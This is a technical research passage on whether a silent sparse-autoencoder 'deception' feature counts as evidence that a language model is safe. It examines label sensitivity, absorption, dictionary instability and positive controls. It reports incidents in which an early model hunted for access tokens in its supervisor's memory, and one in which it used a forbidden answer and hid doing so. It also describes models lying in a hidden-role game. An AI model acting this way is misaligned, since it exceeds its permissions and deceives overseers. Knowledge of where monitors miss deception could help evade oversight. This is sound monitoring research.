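Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested labels with high scores on the standard measure. OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to label 300,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and to score the labels by simulation. About 1,700 labels scored at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these at random. For each label, GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The neurons fired on 64% of these sentences on average. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The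 researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron, and only 50% of it fitted the label. In this report's terms, the labels had a sensitivity of 0.64 and a precision of 0.50. Huang and colleagues call these figures precision and recall, respectively, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron.

Their explanation of how such labels get high scores applies to any rare concept. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses ten excerpts, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The error shows up only if one of the random excerpts mentions 2001. If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Otherwise, the label gets a perfect score even though its sensitivity is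 only one half. Covert deception by an AI model is presumably much rarer in ordinary text than the year 2001, so a deception feature's failures to detect it will hardly ever show up in random excerpts.

### How sensitive autoencoder latents are

Templeton and colleagues graded random latents and random neurons on the same 0 to 3 scale, and the latents fitted their labels much better. But neurons are a weak baseline, and the scale measures precision, so a feature can score well even if it fails to fire on many of the inputs its label describes.

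Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured a latent's sensitivity, which the scale leaves out. A latent may fail to fire on a text because it is unreliable or because its label is wrong. To isolate the first problem, they used no labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen excerpts that activate a latent and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the ten that activate it. They tested an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on a middle layer of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B.

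Most latents did well. Of the 1,347 with an automatic label score of at least 0.9, however, 82 (6%) fired on at most five of the ten new texts, and 23 (1.7%) fired on at most two. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, since a latent with a true sensitivity of 70% will fire on five or fewer of ten texts about 15% of the time. Chance can't explain the 23, because the same latent would fire on two or fewer about once in 600 tries. The new texts were also good imitations. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of actual activating texts.

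The failure rate for the features that a safety claim would use is likely to be higher than the 6% found among well-labelled latents. The new texts imitate the excerpts closely, so the test measures sensitivity to the narrow pattern in the excerpts rather than to the concept in the label. In early trials, Tian and colleagues found that adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because many labels were too general. A claim that deception is absent because a "deception" latent is inactive depends on the wider concept, and the latent is likely to miss more examples of it.

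The other reason is that the researchers tested only latents that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, and dropped those that often stopped firing with less surrounding text. These filters removed 79% of latents in autoencoders of this size. They would probably also have removed the features of high concern in Anthropic's safety-case sketch, which almost never fire in ordinary use, and a feature for carrying out a hidden plan, which may well need a long context.

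Average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Smaller autoencoders of seven different designs showed the same decline. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, so the dictionary most likely to contain a latent for some rare kind of sabotage also has the least reliable latents on average.

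### Labels based on what a feature does

All of these labels describe the inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also wrote labels from the outputs that a feature promotes, and found that these often differ from the input-based labels. They used two methods. The first, which needs less compute, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each possible next token. The tokens with the highest and lowest scores show what the direction promotes and suppresses. The second method fixes the feature at a high value while the model processes 32 random prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model then turns the list of tokens into a label.

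To test a label against a feature's effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues steered the model with that feature and, separately, with two random ones. A judge model saw the label and the three sets of texts, and had to pick the set that matched. A random guess would be right one time in three. In experiments on features from four language models, output-based labels generally did better on this test, and input-based labels did better at predicting what activates a feature. The gaps varied in size, with the largest between 15 and 30 percentage points. Labels that combined all the information usually did best on both tests. The researchers call the output test fairly noisy, and their methods can only describe effects that show up in particular words.

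They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 latents, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41 cases and had no clear relation in 13. In 23 cases the output label was a broader version of the input label, and in the other 23 the two labels described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words related to war. Together, the labels suggest trade wars and bidding wars. Someone who had seen only the steering results would have called it a war feature, and would have been wrong to conclude that a text was not about war because the feature didn't fire on it.

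Output-based labels can help fill gaps in a dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output labels to write prompts for latents that a public database listed as dead, meaning that no text in its dataset had activated them. These prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. But an output label cannot replace a measurement of sensitivity, because steering does not show when a feature fires without steering.

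### The "unsafe and risky code" feature

Even a feature that fires at the right moments and strongly affects behaviour may have no single meaning for safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives an example. An early version of the model had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. It lacked the credentials to sign and said so. The user replied that it had signed changes before. The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the memory of the program supervising it.

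A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired occasionally during this episode, most strongly when the model proposed tools for dumping the program's memory. The label fits these activations well. One might expect turning the feature up to make the model search harder for credentials, and turning it down to make it stop.

The researchers tested this by steering the model with the feature at various strengths and generating new continuations of the transcript. Turning the feature down reduced the search, and the model pursued its task by ordinary means without considering the supervising program's memory. But turning the feature up moderately also reduced the search, because the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. This happened at strengths well below those that made the output incoherent.

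In some other settings, moderate positive steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it, though Anthropic mentions this without showing the data. Anthropic's interpretation is that the feature carries both the idea of the risky action and a sense that the action is bad. On this view, weak steering makes the idea more available to the model, so the model is more likely to act on it, while strong steering brings out the negative connotation, which leads the model to refuse.

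To support this, Anthropic compared the feature with directions extracted from stories about characters feeling various emotions. The ten most similar were all negative and intense, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. But the similarity is slight. At a cosine of 0.13, each of these directions accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. The behavioural evidence is stronger, but the published curve comes from a single transcript and an early version of the model. Steering also adds the same vector at every token, which doesn't happen when the model runs normally.

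If Anthropic's interpretation is right, a lower reading is not always safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when the feature is at 0, in 30% when it is at 5, and in 2% when it is at 10. A claim that the feature stayed below 6 would be true even when the model was at its most dangerous. If further training lowered the typical reading from 10 to 5, the model's behaviour would get worse. A high reading could also come from a model that is about to refuse.

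Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, so researchers may need to work out a feature's role more than once. They need to record the checkpoint with any label that describes such an effect, just as they do with activation readings.

### Reading, writing fiction and acting

Many features fire both on examples of a concept and on discussions of it. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to code with security holes and to prose about security holes. So the label "deception" could be correct for a feature that fires when the model reads a news report about fraud or writes a villain's lies for a novel, as well as when it lies to its user, which is the only one of these cases that would worry a developer.

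Anthropic used features to monitor the training of Mythos Preview. It chose features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and recorded each feature's maximum activation on a sample of transcripts. It flagged a transcript if the maximum was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or attributing it to a fictional character. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. Anthropic therefore needed the transcripts, as well as the activations, to tell whether a feature reflected the model's own behaviour or only something it was reading or writing about.

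Some activations were hard to classify even then. In one transcript, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for it because of a bug. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while the model was considering emptying the files instead, which it then did. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral ones.

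A claim based on a feature's inactivity is weakened only if the feature fires on deception in fiction and in text the model reads, but not when the model itself deceives. This is easy to miss because labels usually come from text that people wrote and the model only read. It may be why the deception-labelled features in DeLeeuw and colleagues' game were inactive during most of the lies. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the feature's sensitivity on transcripts in which the model deceives.

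In one of its examples, Anthropic infers a model's intent partly from the absence of active features. The model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. While working on an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning features were active as it wrote the search, which Anthropic thinks suggests an accident. Once the answer had appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly, and the model used the answer and disguised that it had. These later activations make the earlier inactivity stronger evidence of an accident, because they show that such features can fire in this transcript when the model itself misbehaves. They don't show that the features would also have fired if the model had made the search too broad on purpose.

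## Whether one feature covers a whole concept

Even if a latent's label is accurate, other latents in the same dictionary may cover much of the concept. This happens through splitting and absorption, and training for sparsity encourages both.

### Splitting

A larger dictionary can represent finer distinctions, so it may have separate latents for algebra and geometry where a smaller one has a single latent for mathematics. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L", so neither latent alone covers the letter.

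They looked for such splits by training classifiers to recognise the letter, first from the value of the single best latent, then from the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which is high only if precision and sensitivity are both high. They counted a latent as part of the split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01.

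Splitting does little to weaken a claim that a concept was inactive if researchers know all the parts, since they can check that every part stayed inactive. The parts are also usually easy to recognise, because each clearly relates to the letter.

### Absorption

In absorption, a general latent stops firing wherever a certain more specific latent is active, and the specific latent makes the general one's contribution instead. In an example from Chanin and colleagues, the general latent represents "starts with S" and the specific one represents the word "short".

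Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The token "short" then has the activation s + t, and any other S-word has s plus components that don't matter here. A dictionary with two latents can represent this in two ways:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | fires on every S-word, adds s | fires on "short", adds t |
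| Absorbing | fires on every S-word except "short", adds s | fires on "short", adds s + t |

Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them. If p is the probability that a token is "short" and q the probability that it is some other S-word, the average sum of the latents' values is:

```
faithful:   2p + q
absorbing:   p + q
```

The absorbing dictionary has a lower penalty as long as "short" ever occurs. If latent 1 only weakens by an amount δ on "short", the penalty is p(2 − δ) + q. This falls steadily as δ rises to 1, so training favors full absorption over any intermediate solution.

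Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training a small autoencoder on artificial data. A general feature appeared in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.20, the penalty is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with it. The autoencoder learned the absorbing solution. When the features occurred independently, it learned all of them correctly.

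Templeton and colleagues' penalty also counts the length of each decoder direction. Because s + t has length √2, the penalty for the absorbing solution is 1.41p + q, which is 0.27 in this example and still below 0.30. Newer designs, such as TopK, replace the penalty with a limit on how many latents may be active. Absorption helps under that limit too, because it lets another latent be active.

The same thing happens in a real model. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 looks like a good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can name the word's first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a separately fitted "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five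 times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the activation.

Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than ablating any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, ablating that latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the fact that the word starts with S even though latent 6510, the "starts with S" latent, was zero. Anyone who correctly observed that latent 6510 was inactive on this token and inferred that the concept was absent would have been wrong.

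Sometimes the general latent only weakens. In a variant of the artificial experiment, the strength of the general feature varied. Its latent had an activation of 1.00 when the feature appeared alone and 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. With both present and the general feature at three quarters of its usual strength, the activation fell to zero. A threshold of 0.5 would look reasonable to someone who had seen the general feature only on its own, but it would miss every input that contained both features. The latent can weaken even when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent still dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

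### A hypothetical case with deception

Chanin and colleagues tested only first letters, though they mention that researchers would need latents that fully track deceptive behaviour. The following example is invented.

Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for deception and a specific one for reports that software tests have passed when nobody ran them. Every such report is deceptive, so the dictionary can represent it with fewer active latents, as it did with "short". The specific latent absorbs the deception direction, and the general latent no longer activates on these reports. Someone reading the specific latent's top examples sees a lot of text about tests and labels it "claims about test results", so a search for latents with "deception" in their label will not find it.

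How much this matters depends on where the developer uses the latent. Suppose false test reports make up 1% of deceptive passages on the web but 60% of those in coding sessions, and the general latent fires on every deceptive passage except these reports. Its sensitivity is then 99% on web text but only 40% on coding sessions.

Absorption may affect concepts like deception less than it affects first letters, because "short" always starts with S, but a misleading summary is only arguably deceptive in many cases. The experiment with imperfect overlap suggests that this looser relation weakens absorption but does not prevent it.

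### How often absorption happens

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues needed to know when a latent ought to have fired. They used a linear probe, a direction with a cut-off that researchers fit to labelled examples of a concept. Their procedure for each letter was as follows:

1. Train a probe to recognise tokens that start with the letter.
2. Find the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's latents fires, counting all the parts of any split.
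3. On those tokens, estimate how much ablating each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters.
4. Count a token as a case of absorption if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. It was above zero for every dictionary the researchers tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and others they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. Wider and sparser dictionaries had higher rates. The rate undercounts absorption because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the general latent still fires weakly. It also stops working at around layer 18 of Gemma's 26, because by then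 the model has copied the letter to a later token.

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for larger dictionaries of 65,536 latents, also tested on first letters. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the rate was 27% with the TopK design and 19% with Batch TopK, which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs rather than to each token. Batch TopK dictionaries had a rate of 15% on Llama 3 8B but under 1% on Qwen3-8B, so a rate measured on one model may not hold for another. Rates were no higher for rare letters than for common ones, and Q, J and X were all below 10%.

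Sparser dictionaries also tended to contain first-letter latents with high precision and low sensitivity, while denser ones showed the reverse. Choosing a dictionary for its clean examples therefore tends to miss more instances of the concept, as choosing a high threshold does.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

A claim about a latent also depends on which dictionary the researchers trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary could be the right one, with latents that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

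One test of completeness is to move latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary then reconstructs activations better, it had been missing something. A comparison of dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 Small found that 657 latents in the larger one (43%) had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary's reconstructions were noticeably worse on text where this latent was active, which suggests that it lacked the information altogether.

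Larger dictionaries fill such gaps but tend to combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger one can use nine, one per combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no single latent for "blue". To confirm that nothing blue was present, one would have to check the latents for blue square, blue circle and blue triangle.

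To look for combinations in a real dictionary, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that include scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. But the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, and the study covered two small models. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a complete set of basic latents.

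Even dictionaries of the same size differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched the latents in each pair and counted two as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,000 latents.

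Across nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but the latent matched to it under another seed was unrelated. Overlap was higher for dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty like the one Templeton and colleagues used, and earlier studies of small dictionaries of that kind had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of the differences.

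The deception latent in one dictionary may be missing from another, or cover different cases. This also makes selective reporting possible, since a developer could train nine dictionaries and publish results only for the one whose deception latent happened to stay inactive.

The differences may matter less than these percentages suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latents that recur across seeds account for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting text. The unstable latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur.

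A claim about a whole subspace can hold across training seeds even when a claim about a single latent does not. Suppose that a concept occupies a plane, and that two seeds produce two dictionaries, one with latents along the plane's axes and the other with latents turned by 45 degrees. An activation at (3, 4) gives values of 3 and 4 in the first dictionary but 4.9 and 0.7 in the second. With a threshold of 1, one of the second dictionary's latents is inactive, but the activation's length within the plane is 5 in both.

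### Latents compared with probes

If researchers have labelled examples of a concept, a probe is usually at least as good a detector as a latent. On the first-letter task, no dictionary that Chanin and colleagues tested for Gemma had latents that matched the probes' F1. The comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on that task and the autoencoders were trained without labels. But a developer who wants to detect deception has the same choice between a trained probe and a latent. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a wider benchmark, SAEBench, in which simple classifiers trained directly on activations also often matched or beat latents when labelled data existed. They think autoencoders have the clearest advantage in discovering structure without labels.

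That advantage matters for safety because developers have few genuine examples of a model deceiving them. A probe trained on lies from role-play might learn to recognise role-play rather than lying. An autoencoder, however, might contain a latent for a kind of deception that nobody thought to include in a probe's training set.

Absorption, on the other hand, is a property of the dictionary, not the model, and a probe avoids it. In the two-latent example, the activation on the token "short" is s + t. Its projection onto s is 1, even though the absorbing dictionary's latent for s is 0. Researchers can therefore guard against absorption by reporting both the latent's value and the activation's projection onto the latent's decoder direction. Projections pick up interference from other concepts, so they need a higher threshold, which will miss some weak cases.

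Measuring absorption with Chanin and colleagues' method requires a probe that works. Anyone who has such a probe for deception already has a detector without the latent's gaps, and might do better to base the inactivity claim on the probe. Without such a probe, the absorption rate of a deception latent is unknown.

### Training better dictionaries

Several newer designs reduce absorption. Jin and colleagues compared four of them on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaging over five training runs each:

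| Design | Absorption rate | Fidelity of the model's predictions | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 19.1% | 0.9621 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 0.9615 | 0.930 |
| C²R | 6.6% | 0.9628 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.9597 | 0.931 |

The fidelity score would be 1 if the model predicted text exactly as before when given the reconstruction instead of the real activation. The label scores are almost identical even though absorption varies by a factor of five, so a good label score is not evidence that a latent is free of absorption.

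A Matryoshka autoencoder contains nested dictionaries of latents. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger set that includes them does the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. If "starts with S" is among the early latents and "short" is not, the "starts with S" latent has to activate on the word "short", because the small dictionary has no other latent to represent the word's first letter. The nesting makes reconstruction slightly less accurate.

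OrtSAE discourages latents from having similar directions. C²R, the method that Jin and colleagues propose, penalises pairs of latents with similar directions for splitting a concept between them across a batch of inputs. Jin and colleagues report that C²R consistently had the least absorption, but in their results Matryoshka had a lower rate on Gemma and on Llama 3 8B. C²R did better on Qwen3-8B, where every rate was below 1%.

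The paper's theoretical guarantee also depends on how much of the general feature has leaked into the specific latent. In its model of two latents, the penalty reduces absorption only if this share is above a threshold, which was true for 88.1% of the absorbing pairs that the researchers checked. Using their median figures, the threshold is about 10%, so the penalty would leave some leakage in a typical pair.

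These gains are all for first letters, and they don't make dictionaries stable. Martin-Linares and Ling note that Matryoshka latents are still partly redundant and can differ between training runs. They tried to extract a reusable core by training a dictionary of about 65,000 latents repeatedly, each time carrying over the latents that contributed most to predicting text. After seven rounds, they kept the 197 latents selected in both of the last two rounds.

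This method would probably discard a latent for rare misbehaviour. It scores each latent by a high percentile of its contribution over sampled tokens, and the paper gives the 99th as an example. At that percentile, a latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, however much it matters when it does fire.

### Using a group of latents

Another remedy is to base the claim on a group of latents, but the rule for combining them matters. Zhang and colleagues, who treat concepts as sets and separate precision from sensitivity, study groups that count as active only if every member fires. Adding members to such a group can make it more precise but can never make it fire on more inputs. A claim of inactivity instead needs a group that counts as active if any member fires.

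Zhang and colleagues' geometric results show why the difference matters. A latent of the basic kind fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary. The inputs on which several such latents all fire form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line segment between any two of its points. As a toy example, suppose honest answers lie at 0 on a line, omissions at −3 and invented facts at +3. Any single latent that fires on both kinds of deception also fires on honest answers, and so does any group that requires all its members to fire. Two latents, one firing below −2 and the other above +2, detect both kinds without flagging honest answers if only one of them has to fire. Zhang and colleagues caution that their theorems concern what latents could represent, not what training will find.

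Flagging a transcript when any latent in a group fires increases false alarms. If each of 20 latents fires on 0.5% of harmless transcripts, the group may flag up to 10% of them.

Choosing which latents to include is harder than choosing the rule. Labels are a poor guide, since latent 1085 looks like a latent for the word "short". Similarity to the probe's direction is a better guide, but absorbing latents typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions at each layer, so about 0.8% of random directions would exceed 0.05, or around 130 in a dictionary of 16,000. Researchers can narrow these down by ablating each candidate on known examples of deception, but this finds only latents that matter for the kinds of deception in those examples.

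### What an inactivity claim has to say about related latents

An inactivity claim that is meant to cover a concept has to name the group of latents it relies on and say how the researchers chose them. It has to give the rule for combining them and report the sensitivity of the group as a whole, on inputs like those in the claim. It also has to say whether the result holds in dictionaries trained with other seeds, and what the projections showed where the latents were silent. An invented example might read:

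Dictionaries D1, D2 and D3 for checkpoint C differ only in their random seed. The testers used 500 coding transcripts containing known lies to choose a deception group from each dictionary. Each group consists of every latent that improved a deception classifier's F1 by more than 0.03 on those transcripts, and every latent whose ablation lowered the probability of the lie by more than 10% in any of them. The testers fixed the groups and all thresholds in advance. In 300 held-out transcripts containing known lies, each group fired in at least 282. In 2,000 further transcripts, no latent in any group exceeded its threshold at any token, and no activation's projection onto the classifier's direction exceeded 3.0.

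The sensitivity in this example is at least 94%, but only for lies like those in the 300 transcripts. If neither set of known lies includes a false test report, the latent that absorbs such reports may be missing from all three groups, and a reader could not tell this from the 94%.

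## How much a silent feature counts as evidence

Suppose a deception feature stayed silent in every test. Someone who gave the model a 10% chance of being dangerous should now give it a lower one. How much lower depends on how probable the silence was in each case, which the likelihood ratio compares:

```
likelihood ratio = P(silence if the model is safe) / P(silence if the model is dangerous)
```

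"Dangerous" here means that the model has the disposition at issue, such as a coding assistant's tendency to hide security flaws. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of safety after the tests are the odds before them multiplied by this ratio. If the chance of danger before the tests is 10%, the odds of safety are 9 to 1. A ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged, and a ratio of 10 raises them to 90 to 1, or about a 1.1% chance of danger.

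### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

If a feature is more likely to fire in a dangerous model than in a safe one, its silence is always some evidence of safety, though it may be very little. The chances of firing and silence add up to 1 for each model, so the feature is also more likely to be silent in a safe model. This reasoning measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio, as the philosopher Elliott Sober does in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), which examines the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. On this measure, the saying is false as a general rule.

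Sober's central example is the search for fossils of intermediate forms between two species. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intermediate form certainly existed if the species share an ancestor, that there is a 50% chance one existed if they don't, and that palaeontologists find 1% of the forms that existed. The chance of finding an intermediate fossil is then 1% if the species share an ancestor and 0.5% if they don't, so a find doubles the odds of common ancestry. The chance of finding nothing is 99% if they share an ancestor and 99.5% if they don't, so finding nothing lowers those odds by only about 0.5%.

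Sober also discusses a fishing net with holes that small fish can slip through. Every fish in the catch is longer than ten inches, but this isn't evidence that the lake has no small fish, because the catch would have looked the same either way. Similarly, if a dictionary has no latent that responds to some kind of deception, the fact that its latents are silent is no evidence about whether that kind of deception is present.

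### From a dangerous model to a firing feature

Four conditions must hold for a feature to fire because a model is dangerous. The table gives an illustrative probability for each, assuming the conditions above it hold, and shows how many of 100 dangerous models would remain after each one.

| Condition | Probability | Models left, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one test brings the disposition out | 0.5 | 50 |
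| The model represents what it is doing as the concept in the label | 0.7 | 35 |
| The latent responds | 0.8 | 28 |
| The activation passes the threshold | 0.9 | 25.2 |

The feature therefore detects about 25% of dangerous models, even though three of the four probabilities are fairly high. These probabilities quantify the premises of the safety argument. How closely the tests resemble deployment affects whether the disposition appears in them. The necessity and no-avoidance premises affect whether the model represents it as deception, and the label and coverage premises affect whether the latent responds.

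Multiplying the probabilities doesn't require the conditions to be independent, because each probability already assumes the conditions above it. But each probability then has to be measured on cases that meet those conditions. The 0.8 has to come from cases in which a model deceives someone and represents this as deception, so a response rate measured on news reports about fraud can't be used for it.

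The threshold can also exclude more transcripts containing the behaviour than it appears to. Anthropic, for example, used a top-1% threshold to monitor Claude Mythos Preview. If 3% of the transcripts in the reference set contained the behaviour, at most a third of those could have passed the threshold, however well the latent responded.

Suppose the feature stays silent in 95% of safe models, and 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. The feature is then silent in 855 safe models and about 75 dangerous ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.748, or about 1.27, so silence lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 8%. If the feature detected 90% of dangerous models, it would be silent in only 10 of them, and silence would lower the chance to about 1.2%. To reach 90% detection, the four probabilities would have to average about 0.974.

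The same weak feature would still be useful as an alarm. It fires in about 25 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, so when it fires, the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to 36%. A developer who has seen a feature reveal real misbehaviour may therefore overestimate how strongly its silence indicates safety.

Of the 75 dangerous models in the table in which the feature is silent, 50 have a disposition that no test brought out. Another 15 represented their behaviour in some other way, the latent failed to respond in 7, and about 3 stayed below the threshold. Better tests would help more here than a better dictionary, because even a perfect detector would miss the 50, and a silent feature would still leave a 5.5% chance of danger.

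These results depend on invented inputs, but the conclusion holds under fairly large changes to them. If the four probabilities were 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the chance of danger would fall only to 9.9%. If they were 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, it would fall to 6.2%.

The result is more sensitive to how often the feature is silent in safe models. If it is silent in only 75% of them, the likelihood ratio is 1.00 and silence is not evidence either way. If it is silent in 60%, the ratio is 0.80 and silence raises the chance of danger to 12%. A feature could behave this way if it fires when a model recognises a harmful request and refuses it, as the "unsafe and risky code" feature in Mythos Preview may do.

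### Positive controls

A positive control is a case known to contain the problem being tested for. Medical laboratories run a sample that contains the virus alongside the patients' samples, and if that sample tests negative, they don't trust the other negative results. For a deception feature, the equivalent is a set of transcripts in which a model is known to have deceived someone.

Such transcripts test only part of the table. The deception has already happened in them, so they can't show whether the developer's tests would have brought it out. They do show whether the model represents it as deception, whether the latent responds and whether the activation passes the threshold. In the invented claim about three dictionaries, the sensitivity to known lies was at least 94%. If the tests bring out the disposition in half of dangerous models, a sensitivity of 94% falls to 47% overall, and silence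 reduces a 10% chance of danger to 5.8%.

A more complete control is for testers to run their whole procedure, including the ordinary tests, on a model organism whose flaw they don't know. The result covers all four conditions for that flaw. Whether it applies to other flaws depends on how similar they are to that one.

Positive controls should also be separate from the examples researchers used to choose the feature. They need matched negative controls, in which a model tells the truth in otherwise similar circumstances. A feature that fires in every transcript of a bluffing game, even when the player is honest, would pass the positive control but be useless as a detector.

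### A positive control that failed

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted a game of hidden allegiances from the party game Secret Hitler, and it is close to a positive control. The model's instructions state which side it is on, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was merely evasive. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and a newly elected president can pardon offenders. Gemma 2, playing the leader of the Fascists, replied, "Let me be unequivocally clear: I am a Liberal."

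The features came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. DeLeeuw and colleagues searched the labels of about 16,000 features for keywords such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood". Four of the features they found were silent during most of the lies, and only the secrecy feature fired reliably.

The paper doesn't report how often each feature fired, so its results can't go straight into the table. Suppose, though, that a feature fires in one in five lies and that the tests bring out the disposition half the time. The feature then detects 10% of dangerous models, and if it stays silent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only from 10% to 9.5%. A developer who had read only the feature's label would have no reason to expect such a small drop.

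This failure may not generalise, for several reasons. Two of the silent features had labels about political falsehoods and misinformation in the news, so it is unclear whether they should fire when a player lies about its role. DeLeeuw and colleagues also report silence on some examples from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader and hid its use of inside information, but Gemma was only reading those lies, not telling them. An appendix lists "deception and betrayal" among features that are "consistently flagged", which is hard to reconcile with the main text unless it refers to the keyword search. The models were also instructed to play "ruthlessly to win", so their lies may have been closer to following instructions than to the covert deception that worries developers. The researchers acknowledge this and warn that their observations may not extend beyond the dictionaries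 they examined.

Using the secrecy feature as the detector instead might not work, because the prompt is full of secret roles and hidden loyalties, and the feature could fire on those whether or not the model lies. The paper doesn't report how often the feature fires during honest speeches. This could have been measured, since the models sometimes told the truth. Grok 3, for example, lied in only 2 of 10 trials.

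The steering results are also mixed. The headline finding is that none of the more than 100 deception-related features the researchers tried in Llama 3.3 70B stopped the lies when steered alone. Suppressing three features together occasionally did, but the output became much less coherent. Turning a feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" up to its maximum could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. So at least one feature with a related label did influence lying, although its label describes people being deceived.

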